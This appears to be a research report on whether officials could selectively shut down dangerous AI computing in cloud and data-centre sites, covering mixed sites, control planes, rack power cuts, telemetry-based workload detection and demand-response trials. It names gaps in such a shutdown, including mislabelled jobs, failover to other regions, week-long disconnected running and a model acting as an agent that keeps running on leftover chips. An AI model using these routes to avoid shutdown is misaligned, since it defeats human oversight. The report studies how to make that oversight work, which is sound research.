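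If the proportions in the list still held in December, between 17 and 27 per cent of the world's AI computing would be on surveyed sites that are probably dedicated to AI. Uncertainty about the survey's coverage widens this range to between about 11 and 47 per cent. The rest includes unsurveyed campuses as well as mixed sites, so not all of it can be assumed to share sites with essential services. Still, these figures do not support a confident claim that closing dedicated campuses would stop most AI.

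Separate sites can still be close together. While looking for Meta's Prometheus site in a business park in New Albany, Ohio, the researchers came across AWS and Microsoft sites. A shutoff switch inside Meta's buildings would not affect those sites, but a cut further up the electricity network might if they share lines or a substation with Meta.

### AI in ordinary cloud regions

The survey's most important gap is inference at smaller and older sites. An AI developer's best-known campus often holds only part of its computing. Amazon's New Carlisle campus, which Anthropic uses, had about 500,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. Anthropic had about 1.19 million in total, by the median estimate in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). More than half of its computing was elsewhere, on chips rented from Amazon and Google. Closing New Carlisle would have hurt Anthropic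 badly but left it with plenty of chips to run its models.

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent the rest from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle, CoreWeave and others, and both have been adding providers. OpenAI signed with Google in 2025 and with Amazon in February 2026. An official who wanted to stop one developer's models would have to reach every company that rents hardware to it.

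The developers' models also run on chips outside those rentals. When a bank uses an OpenAI model through Microsoft's hosted AI model service, Microsoft supplies and controls the chips, so OpenAI's own total probably does not include them. Epoch AI suggests that this hosted inference might add about 25 per cent to OpenAI's computing, with an upper bound of 50 per cent, and about 25 per cent to Anthropic's. For the two developers together, that comes to roughly 730,000 H100 equivalents, or up to 5 per cent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025.

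Five per cent of the chips is a small share, but it may matter more than any other to a selective shut-off, because many banks and hospitals use AI through hosted services. Some of this computing could be at large AI sites and some is probably in ordinary cloud regions, close to the customers' data, but no public survey shows how much is in each.

Google has reported that about half of its machine learning computing goes to its cloud business, which rents chips to customers and runs Google's own Gemini models for businesses. Google had around 4 million H100 equivalents in operation at the end of 2025, so about 2 million were serving cloud customers. An order to switch off every accelerator in Google's cloud would stop all of those customers' AI, including uses unrelated to the danger.

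Much of the world's AI computing is not used for the most advanced models. By Epoch AI's median estimates, the five best-equipped developers (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI) used about 6.1 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. Its central estimate of the total in operation was 16 million. The rest probably runs smaller developers' models and openly published ones, along with systems for recommendations, biology and robotics. Meta, for example, also uses its accelerators to choose what people see on Instagram. An official concerned about one advanced model would have no reason to stop these other uses.

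OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15 to 20 per cent of the world's operating AI computing at the end of 2025, and their share may rise quickly. In an illustration by Epoch AI, they start at 20 per cent and their computing grows a third faster than the world total each year. Their share then doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 per cent within five. If most of the new capacity went onto campuses built for them, a larger proportion of advanced AI would become easy to cut off separately. If they instead rented spare accelerators in general cloud regions, more of it would share sites with essential services.

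### Sites that change use

A list of dedicated campuses can also go out of date within months. SpaceXAI built Colossus 1 for its own models, but in 2026 it agreed to rent the whole site, about 300,000 H100 equivalents, to Anthropic, along with part of Colossus 2. An official using a list made before that agreement would have shut down Colossus 1 to stop SpaceXAI, but cut off Anthropic instead.

SpaceXAI's parent company, SpaceX, has also rented capacity to Google, according to Epoch AI. Google sells computing to others. If it used those chips to answer requests from its business customers, a site that looked like one AI company's private campus would be supporting services at firms that didn't know the site existed.

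Meta's Prometheus site began in 2017 as a conventional data centre and turned to advanced AI in early 2025, according to GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026), which draws on Epoch AI's data. At the time, its power was forecast to rise from 319 MW to more than 1,360 MW by late 2026. A conversion like this could leave ordinary servers in the older halls while new buildings fill up with accelerators. A satellite image would not show whether Meta left any ordinary servers there.

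Operators can also move computing capacity between uses without altering the building. Third-party estimates suggest that in mid-2025 Meta split its AI chips about evenly between advanced models and the systems that recommend posts and advertisements. Epoch AI thinks it plausible that the share for advanced models has since grown considerably, after Meta made them a priority late that year. OpenAI used a larger share of its computing for research and training in 2024 than in 2025, when the split with inference was roughly even. A site used for training one month may therefore be used for inference in another. A useful register would have to record what each group of machines is currently doing, which only the operators know.

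### An invented example

This example uses invented figures to show why a small share of a provider's AI computing can cause most of the difficulty in a shutdown. The provider's AI draws 1,090 MW across two sites. One is a campus that draws 1,000 MW, all of it for AI. The other is a mixed site that draws 300 MW, of which 90 MW is for AI and 210 MW is for other customers' work, including a bank's payments and a hospital's records.

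The official closes the campus first. This stops 1,000 of the 1,090 MW of AI load, or 92 per cent, without disrupting services at the bank or the hospital.

The last 8 per cent of the AI load is at the mixed site. Closing that site stops 90 MW of AI and 210 MW of other work, or 2.3 MW of other work for each megawatt of AI. The average over both sites is only 0.19 MW of other work for each megawatt of AI, but this is misleading because all of the loss comes from closing the mixed site. The first 1,000 MW of AI can be stopped without affecting other customers.

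The damage from shutting down a mixed site depends on how much of its load is AI. If AI takes a share *a* of the load, each megawatt of AI stopped also stops (1 − *a*) ÷ *a* megawatts of other work. That is 9 MW at a site that is 10 per cent AI, and about 0.4 MW at one that is 70 per cent AI. Megawatts are only a rough guide to harm. A hospital's records system might draw very little power but matter more than everything else in the building, while a bank that has paid for failover may lose its servers there and keep running from another zone.

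An official might reasonably leave the last 8 per cent running. If the worry is a huge training run that needs the whole campus, closing the campus ends it, and the mixed site is too small to take it over. However, at Scher and Thiergart's figure of 130 MW for 100,000 H100 chips, 90 MW would power about 69,000. Epoch AI estimates that a developer with a million H100s could do dozens of training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, at the same time. On that basis, the mixed site could still do at least one.

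If the danger comes from a model that already exists, stopping 92 per cent of the load may achieve very little, because a finished model can run on a small fraction of the machines that trained it. Scher and Thiergart's proposal for limiting the links between chips assumed that a group of 128 chips could still answer text requests. The mixed site has enough power for about 540 such groups, each drawing less than 0.2 MW. Closing the campus would make the model slower or unavailable for most users, but anyone with access to one group of chips at the mixed site could keep using it, as could the model itself if it were acting as an agent there.

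The official would then have to stop all those groups. Cutting the building's power would stop them, but it would also take offline the hospital's records and anything else that could not fail over. The 210 MW of other work could keep running only if the provider could find the accelerators inside the mixed site and shut them down separately.

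## Cloud design documents on separating AI from other work

At the hypothetical mixed site, the other customers' 210 MW stays on only if the provider can find its accelerators and stop them without disrupting the machines beside them. AWS, Microsoft and Google publish documents on how their clouds start, stop and move work, mostly for customers preparing for breakdowns. A selective shut-off would use the same mechanisms. Together, the documents suggest six steps: identify the target, revoke its access, block its new jobs, stop its running ones, drain the accelerator servers and cut the power to their racks.

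### Finding the target

How precisely a provider can shut off AI models depends on who runs them. Amazon Bedrock, AWS's hosted AI model service, keeps one "Model Deployment Account" for each model developer in each region, according to AWS's *Data protection*. AWS staff own these accounts, and the developers cannot access them. AWS could therefore stop one developer's hosted models in a region through a single account, without the developer's help. This would also stop the developer's older models, which the hospital may rely on and the official may have no reason to shut off.

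AWS can block a single model for a single account. According to AWS's *Data retention*, the service marks Claude Fable 5 "unavailable" to a customer whose data settings don't meet the model's conditions. AWS could presumably use a similar check to carry out an order against one model. Hosted models can also fail one at a time. Microsoft's *Azure status history* records a fault that affected GPT-5.2 in seven regions and left every other GPT model working. But Microsoft may route a customer's requests across several regions, so closing one region wouldn't necessarily stop a model.

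Customers who rent accelerators and run their own models are harder to sort. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) rated cutting off an account "highly feasible", since providers control the hardware and already revoke access routinely. It judged that a provider could not cut off a particular model on rented machines without looking at the customer's code or data. If an official names a developer, the provider has accounts to act on, but shutting off a model may also mean reaching a bank that runs its own copy, and the provider has no ready way of knowing that the bank does.

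This step relies on the provider's customer and billing records. Customers can give false details, and a wrong match would cut off somebody else.

### Revoking access and blocking new jobs

Revoking access relies on the identity service, which checks both the bank's permissions and the AI developer's. At AWS, the software that closes accounts and the identity control plane each run in a single US region. According to AWS's *Appendix A*, customers may be unable to close an account if the account-closing software fails. If they can't, both the AI developer and the bank would keep their access.

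An error in this layer can affect services well beyond the target. In February 2026, a wrong setting on Microsoft-managed storage accounts disrupted virtual machines and identity services for over ten hours (Singal, 2026, *Azure outage disrupts VMs and identity services for over 10 hours*).

The provider must next refuse new work. AWS's *Control planes and data planes* lists the control plane's tasks in launching a server, and the provider could in principle refuse at several of them. Google's Borg has admission control, which decides whether a cluster accepts a job. *Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg* (Verma, Pedrosa and colleagues, 2015) describes clusters of up to tens of thousands of machines running jobs from many thousands of applications, with different jobs sharing machines. The software that would refuse the AI developer's jobs may therefore also admit everyone else's.

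One method is to set the developer's quota, the amount of computing it may use, to zero. But quota changes have gone wrong before. Redpanda's *Behind the scenes* attributes the Google Cloud outage of June 2025 to an automated quota update.

AWS rolls out changes gradually to limit the damage from a bad one. According to AWS's *Static stability using Availability Zones*, its engineers try new software on one machine, then on a fraction of the servers, and two zones in the same region receive it on different days. Shutting off AI everywhere within an hour would leave no time for that. If the shut-off needed new software or untested settings, a mistake could reach every zone at once, including the zones the bank would fail over to.

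Staff have to block AI tasks from starting before they stop the ones already running. Borg automatically reschedules tasks that lose their machine, according to wuql20's *Google Borg (Predecessor of Kubernetes)*. If staff stopped the AI tasks first, the same software that restarts a payment program after a machine fails might restart them on other machines.

### Why running work survives a control plane failure

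AWS's *Static stability* is named after the principle that running servers can keep working without the control plane. Each physical machine stores its own copy of the information it needs to route traffic, and it continues using that copy if the control plane fails. The machine may miss later changes, including deletions.

Engineers separate the control plane from the work it manages because the control plane has more components and so breaks more often, and they don't want a hospital's records to go down with it. Microsoft's *Azure control plane and data plane* likewise says customers can still read and write their stored data when the management address is unavailable. During the AWS failure of October 2025, one database company lost its control plane for over two hours, but none of its running databases lost capacity or connectivity in that phase of the outage, according to sysdesign-wiki's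 *Control plane impact without data plane impact*.

The rule also protects AI that is already running, so an official who had the control plane switched off would only freeze the region in its current state. The hospital could not replace a server that broke. Redpanda's customers faced a milder version of this problem in June 2025. sysdesign-wiki's *Behind the scenes* (2025) reports that the company's clusters came through well, except for a test cluster that lost a server and waited about two hours for another.

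How long AI would last in a frozen region depends on the workload. A large training run probably wouldn't last long without spare machines, because its chips work in sync and one failed server can stall the rest. A chatbot that runs as many separate copies would lose them one by one as servers failed.

Some systems have a stated limit on how long they can run while disconnected. Google sells clusters of machines that sit on a customer's premises, normally under a control plane in Google's cloud. Customers can choose a local control plane instead, and Google Cloud's *Survivability mode* says their work continues for up to seven days after the connection drops. A hospital might choose this to get through a network failure, but an AI developer who had chosen it could also keep running for up to a week after the official ordered the link cut.

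### Stopping jobs and draining servers

Since running work continues by default, somebody has to stop it deliberately, normally through the control plane, which may be unavailable when the official needs it. On 10 September 2025, Microsoft warned customers in one US region that commands to create, delete, start or stop virtual machines might fail, and the problem lasted about 11 hours, according to IsDown's *Outage in Microsoft Azure* (2025). Nine days later, the same kinds of command failed in West Europe for 45 minutes, according to Graphisoft's *Microsoft Incident* (2025). The first problem would have outlasted an official's one-hour deadline. However, these were customers' commands, and Microsoft's own staff may have other ways to reach a machine.

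Azure sends all management requests through one gateway, except in environments such as US government and China, which have separate gateways. *Deep Dive* (Burns and Pannell, 2022) describes a 35-hour fault in the main gateway that also affected Microsoft's internal services. A shut-off that flooded this gateway with stop commands could delay a bank's urgent request for more servers.

A shut-off command could also stop the wrong jobs. A command to stop "all accelerator jobs" would include the hospital's scan analysis, and a badly written one might stop the provider's own systems. In June 2019 Google's maintenance software stopped the jobs that controlled its network in several locations, according to BTW Media's *One policy every region*. Labelling jobs helps prevent such mistakes. *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* describes a test in which software used job priorities to cut a cluster's power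 by about 30 per cent in 40 seconds, and a shut-off would need to sort jobs in a similar way.

Draining a server means sending it no new work and either moving its remaining work elsewhere or letting it finish. By this stage the target's jobs have stopped, so the remaining work on the accelerator servers belongs to other customers. Moving it requires working load balancers, a working network and spare machines in another zone. AWS offers customers a "zonal shift", which steers their traffic away from a zone. AWS's *Data and control planes for zonal shift* distinguishes the part of the service built to keep working in an emergency from the part that may not. But the hospital's scan analysis can move only if another zone has free accelerators that the order does not cover.

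Shifting traffic can also overload the place that receives it. During an Azure fault on 30 September 2026, engineers shifted traffic but stopped after the relief proved temporary and the load rose again, according to Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026).

A half-drained zone may be worse for the bank than a dead one. Load balancers move traffic away from servers that fail a health check, but a server can pass the check and still work badly. AWS gives the arithmetic for a request that passes through *N* services, each spread evenly over three zones, one of which is faulty:

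*P*(request avoids the faulty zone) = (2/3)^*N*

If a third of the machines are faulty, a payment that uses one service has a 67 per cent chance of avoiding them. For a payment that uses three services, the chance falls to about 30 per cent, so the fault could affect about 70 per cent of payments. AWS's basic services keep each request inside one zone, so the chance stays at 67 per cent however many of them the request uses. The bank's own programs get that benefit only if the bank has designed them the same way.

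### Cutting power to the racks

If the earlier steps have worked, the racks hold nothing that anyone still needs, and cutting their power only ensures that the AI cannot restart. Cutting power is also the fallback if those steps have failed.

*Mitigating Data Centers Load Risks and Enabling Grid Support Functions* (2026) describes a typical hyperscale site as several buildings divided into halls and then into pods. Each pod has its own transformer, diesel generator and two battery systems. Staff at such a site could cut power to a pod full of accelerators and leave the next pod running. This would disconnect more machines at once, and separate them more cleanly, than going rack by rack. Some sites duplicate every power path, so opening a switch on one path would leave the machines running on the other.

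Shutting off the pod shuts off everything inside it, including any general servers, storage or network switches that other customers use. The design does not show where a provider has put each type of machine.

Some operators already plan to let certain machines lose power. Data centres typically keep 10 to 50 per cent of their power capacity in reserve. *When the Metaverse Meets Carbon Neutrality* (2023) summarises a design that shrinks this reserve by identifying work that can tolerate a power failure, such as offline 3D rendering or a web search service with copies in other zones. A provider that used this design would already have identified much of the work it could shut off in a selective power cut. But the cut would not stop a chatbot that also had copies in other zones.

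### Telling AI from other work

All six steps assume that the provider knows which work is AI. Heim and colleagues interviewed six cloud companies and found that they often already collect the technical data that could help tell. The main signs, and the cases in which they mislead, are these:

| Sign | What suggests AI | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Chip type | The customer rents accelerators | Science, graphics and video use them too; small models can run on ordinary processors |
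| Network traffic | Thousands of chips exchange data in regular patterns and send little to the internet, which suggests training | Inference on a few chips has no such pattern |
| Power draw | Weeks near full power suggest training; an uneven draw suggests inference | Other work can have a similar rhythm |
| Customer records | The account's owner, stated purpose and hours of chip use | False details; work split among several providers |

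Size is the simplest filter. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that providers calculate each customer's computing from their records:

*computing* = *peak speed* × *utilisation* × *active seconds* × *number of accelerators*

If 100,000 accelerators, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, ran at 40 per cent of that speed for 30 days, they would perform about 10²⁶ operations. That is the level at which a US executive order, rescinded in January 2025, required developers to report a training run. No hospital would use nearly that much computing. But 128 of these accelerators, still enough to run a trained model, would perform only about two-millionths as many operations in an hour. The proposal also has providers report twice a year, which would not help within the hour unless they could produce the figures on demand.

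Power readings reveal more about what a chip is doing. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine readings that Nvidia's chips already produce, such as temperature, memory use and power, taken once a second. Over 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, their program correctly classified 98.2 per cent of cases as training or other work. The runs included physics simulations, rendering and video processing, so the result is directly relevant to the fear that scientific computing will be mistaken for AI. Accuracy fell for some jobs the researchers had disguised.

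*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) reports 97 per cent accuracy in distinguishing training, inference and non-AI work, using five-second recordings from a sensor clamped around the power cable of a single Nvidia H200. Training was distinguishable mainly because the chip draws power differently while it updates the model, which does not happen during inference. The method requires someone to install the sensor, and it is not yet known whether it works on other chips.

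*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a way to detect training from a whole site's electricity supply. During training, the chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second, which makes the site's power use rise and fall. The method tracks this rhythm as it drifts. In simulated data, it detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, but any other load with a similar cycle can also trigger it. Even from a correct alarm, the official would learn only that somebody on the site was training a model.

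These researchers mostly considered a harder case than the official's, in which an operator hides its work from a regulator. A cooperating provider can read its own chips and billing records, and a customer cannot easily falsify either. The official's bigger problem is that most jobs are not training, so even a low error rate produces many false alarms. Suppose a region runs 10,000 accelerator jobs, of which 100 are training. Rahman and Tajdari's program wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of other work, so it would flag roughly 300 other jobs along with 99 of the training jobs. If the official stopped everything on the list, about three quarters of the stopped jobs would not be training. If the provider first narrowed the search to, say, 20 very large jobs, it could expect less than one false alarm.

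That works for a big training run but fails for small inference jobs, where the official would need to know which model is running. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings alone can reliably sort work against a determined state, and they also expect inference to be hard to track.

Encryption further limits the search for AI work. Providers design their systems so that staff cannot normally inspect a customer's code and data, which is one reason banks and hospitals trust them. Hosted services allow more inspection. Bedrock follows what AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* calls a "zero operator access" model, but with exceptions. For Claude Fable 5, AWS keeps all traffic for up to 30 days so that software can check it for abuse.

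### Cloud providers as overseers

Heim and colleagues proposed four roles for cloud providers beyond following orders in an emergency: securing AI systems, keeping records, verifying what customers do and enforcing the rules. Enforcement could range from slowing a customer's work to closing its account. When they wrote, the executive order was in force and the US government was preparing to make cloud companies check the identity of foreign customers. The order's repeal removed the legal framework they had used as their main example.

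*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would require cloud providers to verify customers above a certain size and refuse those they cannot verify. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that a refused customer can split its work among several providers. To address this, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes that providers share information with one another. Officials might face the same problem after a shut-off if the developer moved to another provider.

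*Beyond Training* (2026) applies these duties to inference, where they fit less well. Checking individual requests intrudes on users far more than counting the chips in a training run, and openly published models can run on machines that no large cloud company controls. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) doubts that monitoring at the necessary scale would be legally or commercially viable, even with privacy-protecting technology.

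A provider may be able to carry out a selective shut-off using customer records alone, since it can know that an account belongs to a hospital without reading the hospital's requests. It needs an up-to-date list of its large AI customers, their accelerators and the essential services nearby, and it has to compile that list before an official requests a shut-off.

### What providers rehearse

Design documents describe how a system should behave, but engineers can test only some of that behavior. Microsoft's *Shared responsibility for reliability* reports that the company runs drills that take down a full region, using regions that match the ones its customers use. Customers can run smaller drills with tools Microsoft sells, which shut down their virtual machines in one zone or block their access to the identity service.

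Such drills are good evidence about failover, but they remove everything in one place while the rest of the cloud stays healthy. The official's order would stop one kind of work in many places while other work there kept running. It would also put heavy demands on the identity service, the control plane and the load balancers within the same hour. Google Cloud warns that zones in a region will sometimes fail together. Its availability targets, such as 99.9 per cent for a single virtual machine's zone, cover ordinary service, not the probability that a bank's payments would continue while staff stopped every accelerator around them.

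## Trials that reduced AI work while other services ran

Electricity shortages have led some companies to practise turning down chosen computing jobs when a utility asks, while keeping the rest running. The power industry calls this demand response. It is closer to the official's order than cloud companies' failover drills, which take down everything in one place. A data centre that agrees to demand response can often connect to the grid sooner, because the utility doesn't have to build for the site's full load when demand peaks. Although no company designed these trials to test a selective shut-off, they are the closest available to a controlled test of one.

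### Delaying work on shared machines

The best evidence from mixed sites comes from Google. *Carbon-Aware Computing for Datacenters* (Radovanović, Koningstein and colleagues, 2021) describes a system the company built to run computing jobs in the hours when the grid's electricity is cleanest. The system sorts jobs by whether they can be delayed. Search, Maps, YouTube and cloud customers' virtual machines have to run at once, but some internal work, including machine learning, simulation and video processing, can wait as long as it finishes within 24 hours. Google's scheduler, Borg, places both kinds of work on the same clusters.

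Each day the system sets hourly limits on how much of a cluster's capacity jobs may reserve the next day. Urgent jobs take what they need first, and when the cluster reaches its limit, the delayable jobs wait in a queue. The plan for delayable work in hour *h* is

*work*(*h*) = (1 + *δ*(*h*)) × *T* ÷ 24

where *T* is the day's total and *δ*(*h*) is the change from an even spread. Google requires the 24 values of *δ* to add up to zero, so work that it holds back in one hour runs in another. A shut-off would set *δ* to −1 in every hour, which the rule forbids. Tightening the limit wouldn't guarantee a stop either. It applies to the cluster as a whole and includes a margin for surprises in urgent demand, and delayable jobs can use whatever the urgent ones leave.

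Google tested the system on one campus for two months from February 2021. Each day, each cluster had a 50 per cent chance of running under the limits. Power in the limited clusters fell by 1 to 2 per cent on average in the hours with the dirtiest electricity. Results varied a lot between clusters. In one, delayable work fell by about half and power by about 8 per cent for six hours. In another, urgent jobs filled so much of the cluster that the limits had no real effect.

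Random assignment makes this a better experiment than most of the later trials, and the machines were shared. But it measured power, not how well Search or the customers' machines performed. Google says the system is designed to leave them unaffected, which follows from the scheduler's priorities. The system also counted work on ordinary processors, so the result is weak evidence about accelerators. Under longer and deeper limits, some delayable jobs moved to other clusters, so an official would have to block them in every cluster at once.

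### Google's agreements to pause AI

Google first sold this flexibility to grid operators in Belgium and Taiwan by delaying tasks such as processing YouTube videos. In 2024, it worked with the Omaha Public Power District, a Nebraska utility, to reduce the power that machine learning used during three grid events. Google's *How we’re making data centers more flexible to benefit power grids* announced two agreements in August 2025, with Indiana Michigan Power and the Tennessee Valley Authority, that were its first to target machine learning. According to Canary Media's *Google’s new plan to keep its data centers from stressing the grid*, the US Department of Energy had looked for American data centres that adjusted their work to the grid and found only Google's.

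*A new milestone for smart, affordable electricity growth* (Terrell, 2026) reports further agreements with Entergy Arkansas, Minnesota Power and DTE Energy, bringing the total to 1 GW. That is about the IT power of Amazon's whole New Carlisle campus, but it is contracted capacity, not a measured result. Google's announcement gives no figures for the size or length of the Omaha reductions.

Google acknowledges that only some sites can offer flexibility, and that this flexibility covers only "a portion" of their machine learning. It says the flexibility of a given data centre is limited because Search, Maps and cloud customers in essential industries such as healthcare need high reliability.

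A site where hospitals' and banks' servers use most of the power can offer a utility only a small reduction, even if pausing its AI would be simple. Google's statement therefore doesn't show that stopping AI would hurt hospitals. It does suggest that essential services and machine learning share at least some Google sites, and that Google can tell them apart well enough to promise a utility power cuts from machine learning. It is unknown how much machine learning Google would leave running, for instance because Search or a hospital's program uses it.

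### The Phoenix trial

Emerald AI, which sells software for fitting AI work to the electricity supply, ran a more detailed trial in May 2025. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, which used a cluster of 256 Nvidia A100 accelerators in Oracle's Phoenix cloud region. On two days, as local electricity demand peaked, the software had to cut the cluster's power by 25 per cent over 15 minutes and keep it at that level for three hours. It met the target both times.

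Each job had a label for the average slowdown its user would accept over three to six hours: none, 10 per cent, 25 per cent or 50 per cent. The software could lower the power limit on a job's chips, take some of the chips away or pause the job. It saved a training job's progress before pausing it. The software slowed or paused training, fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) and inference that nobody was waiting for, but not real-time inference.

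The team tried four mixes of jobs. In one, the software could slow training and fine-tuning on 208 chips but had to leave inference on the other 48 alone. In another, 112 chips ran protected inference, so the whole reduction had to come from the other 144. All 212 jobs across the 33 experiments stayed within their agreed limits.

Most of the paper's writers work for Emerald AI, whose product was being tested, though the local utility Salt River Project and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for the power industry, also took part. More importantly for this report, the trial measured only one AI cluster, and the paper reports nothing about the other customers of the Phoenix site, a commercial cloud data centre. Those customers had little reason to notice anything, since the software controlled only the chips in the trial.

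The software also ran in the customer's own layer, where it controlled the AI jobs through the program that managed them and a small process on each server. A developer that wanted to keep its model running could decline to install the software. Phoenix is therefore good evidence of what a willing customer can do with its own jobs, but weak evidence of what a provider could do if the customer objected.

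### London, Virginia and Illinois

A second Emerald AI trial took place in London in December 2025. Emerald AI, EPRI, National Grid and Nebius' *Power-Flexible AI Factories* (2026) describes a cluster of 96 Nvidia Blackwell Ultra accelerators, drawing 130 kilowatts, at a site Nebius built for AI. Over five days, EPRI and National Grid, which runs the transmission network in England and Wales, sent 22 requests containing more than 200 separate power targets. Some requests came without the advance warning given in the first trial, and the software did not know when jobs would start or finish.

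The cluster met every target. The 30 per cent cut in 40 seconds, mentioned earlier, was in response to a replay of a 2019 lightning strike that had cut off power to 1.1 million British customers. After another surprise request, the cluster reduced its load by 40 per cent in about a minute. It also made longer cuts of 10 to 40 per cent over two to ten hours. In a ten-hour test, the highest-priority jobs kept 98.8 per cent of their normal performance.

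The protected jobs on the London cluster were also AI jobs. The cluster ran training, fine-tuning and batch inference, so a "critical" job was one that somebody had ranked above other AI jobs. It ran no payment programs, patient record systems or chatbots with people waiting for replies.

*Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (Williams, Colangelo and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of inference at two Oracle sites. Clusters of 80 Nvidia H100s in Ashburn, Virginia, and in Chicago answered requests from a benchmarking tool to the same model. The team lowered the power limit on the Ashburn chips over 15 minutes and held it there for three hours. A load balancer detected the slowdown and moved about a tenth of the traffic to Chicago, where power use rose by 3.1 kilowatts. At Ashburn, the first piece of each answer arrived about 30 milliseconds later than usual, a delay a person would hardly notice.

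This was a success for the utility in Virginia, but it would have failed an official trying to stop the model, because servers in another state automatically continued to handle its requests.

| Trial | Size | Reduction | Notice | Kind of site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google campus, 2021 | All clusters on the campus | 1–2% on average, in the dirtiest hours | One day | Mixed |
| Phoenix, 2025 | 256 chips | 25% for 3 hours | Forecast peaks | Commercial cloud; measurements cover the AI cluster only |
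| London, 2025 | 96 chips, 130 kW | Up to 40%; up to 10 hours | None for some requests | Built for AI |
| Virginia and Illinois | 160 chips, 120 kW | A tenth of requests moved; 3 hours | 15-minute ramp | Commercial cloud; measurements cover the AI clusters only |

More trials have followed or are planned. Nvidia lists one in Portland, and the City of Santa Clara in California announced a pilot with Emerald AI in April 2026, with results to come. The largest, Aurora, is also an AI site, a facility of nearly 100 MW in Virginia that the partners planned for 2026.

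### Ranking work by importance

All of these trials depend on a ranking of jobs. Microsoft had already built one that covers whole racks and includes ordinary cloud customers. *Flex* (Zhang, Kumbhare and colleagues, 2021) describes it. Microsoft's Flex system runs extra servers on the power capacity that data centres keep in reserve, and sheds load quickly if part of the power supply fails.

In Microsoft's layout, four battery units share a room's load. If one fails when all four are fully loaded, the other three must carry 133 per cent of their rated load, which they can do for only 10 seconds. In that time, the software has to detect the failure, select racks and cut the room's load by a quarter.

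It chooses from three classes of work. Services with copies in other zones, such as the Bing search engine, can lose power completely. Work that tolerates some slowing, including many customers' virtual machines, gets less power. Everything else stays as it is. In Microsoft's typical mix these classes made up 13, 56 and 31 per cent of the load. Slowed racks keep 75 to 85 per cent of their allotted power, so Flex can shed

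13 + 56 × (0.15 to 0.25) ≈ 21 to 27 per cent

of the room's load, which is about what the worst case requires.

Flex also lets the operators of each service define an "impact function", which gives the harm, from 0 to 1, of losing any given share of the service's racks. The software picks the rack whose loss would do the least harm, recalculates, and repeats until the load is safe. If a service can move its work elsewhere, its operators may set the harm at zero until most of its racks are lost. Operators of a virtual machine service can set the harm at 1 for a few management racks, which the software then avoids unless it can't make the load safe without them. An official would want the same protection for the racks that run the control plane.

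In several data centres, Microsoft has run the part of Flex that reacts to failures, at first where some work could be slowed but none could be shut down. This is the best evidence that a provider can act on chosen racks in a mixed building within seconds without the customers' help. In 2021 Microsoft's engineers were less sure about accelerators, which might not have had the same power controls as ordinary processors, but the Emerald AI trials have largely settled that doubt.

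An official trying to shut off a dangerous AI service needs a shutdown list that contains only that service, however valuable or well protected it is. Flex does not rank services this way. By default, it slows whatever it can before it shuts anything down. It shuts down only services that have copies elsewhere, and it warns them so that they can start up in another zone. A dangerous chatbot with copies in three zones might lose power in one, but Flex would help it move to the others. The software in the Phoenix trial would have left a live chatbot alone.

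Newer research tends to rank computing jobs by monetary value. *Job-Level Workload Allocation for Data Centers Under Flexible Interconnections* (Mishra, Omidi and Almassalkhi, 2026) describes a way to divide limited power according to each job's value, on the grounds that a job's output is worth far more than its electricity. In a model of a 100 MW data centre over a year, this lowered the cost of meeting the grid's limits. The rule is sensible for a few hours of grid strain, but it might well place a popular AI model above a clinic's records unless somebody gave the records a price that reflected the harm of losing them.

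Another approach is to keep a service running at lower quality. *Creating Power Flexibility in Datacenters via Query Routing* (2026) describes sending some AI requests to smaller models, which use less power. This could help with a selective shut-off. If the official is concerned about one very capable model, a smaller one might still summarise the hospital's records. However, the smaller models need free accelerators, and the possible power saving shrinks when fewer are available. In the paper's example, the saving also falls to 0.49 MW in the busy evening hours, compared with a weekly average of 0.6 MW.

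### What a full shut-off would add

The largest power reduction in any of these trials was 40 per cent. *Shift or curtail* (2026) cites hardware measurements that put the flexibility of typical AI jobs at 18 to 55 per cent of their average power, so a developer might lose half its power and still have a working model. Pausing a job, however, stops it completely, and Emerald AI's software did this routinely. To turn a trial into a shut-off, the operator would have to pause every job on the official's list, whereas the trials paused only enough jobs to meet a power target. The operator would also have to prevent those jobs from resuming from their saved progress when the event ended, which the trials were designed to allow.

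A utility judges success by how much power a site draws from the grid, which would badly mislead an official who wanted to know whether AI work had been reduced. Parker (2026), in *Emerald AI, Google and NVIDIA Launch Alliance*, notes that a flexible data centre can also draw less from the grid by discharging its batteries or using generation paired with the site. All of its AI could therefore run at full speed during an event that the utility counts as successful. The same is true of government orders to data centres during grid emergencies and of British connection agreements under which the network may cut a customer's supply by up to 100 per cent. Both reduce what a site takes from the grid, and generators can make up the difference.

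The labels would also be less reliable in a shut-off. In Phoenix they reflected how much slowing users would tolerate, and nobody had a reason to lie. A developer expecting a shut-off would put its most important training run in the tier that allows no slowing, so the provider would have to assign the labels itself, from its own records.

The official's one hour is probably plenty if the software is already installed and the jobs are labelled. Google set its limits a day ahead, and the Phoenix team measured how each job responded to power cuts before the events began, but the London cluster responded within about a minute to requests that came without warning. Installing the software and agreeing on the labels would take much longer than an hour, so both would have to be done before an emergency.

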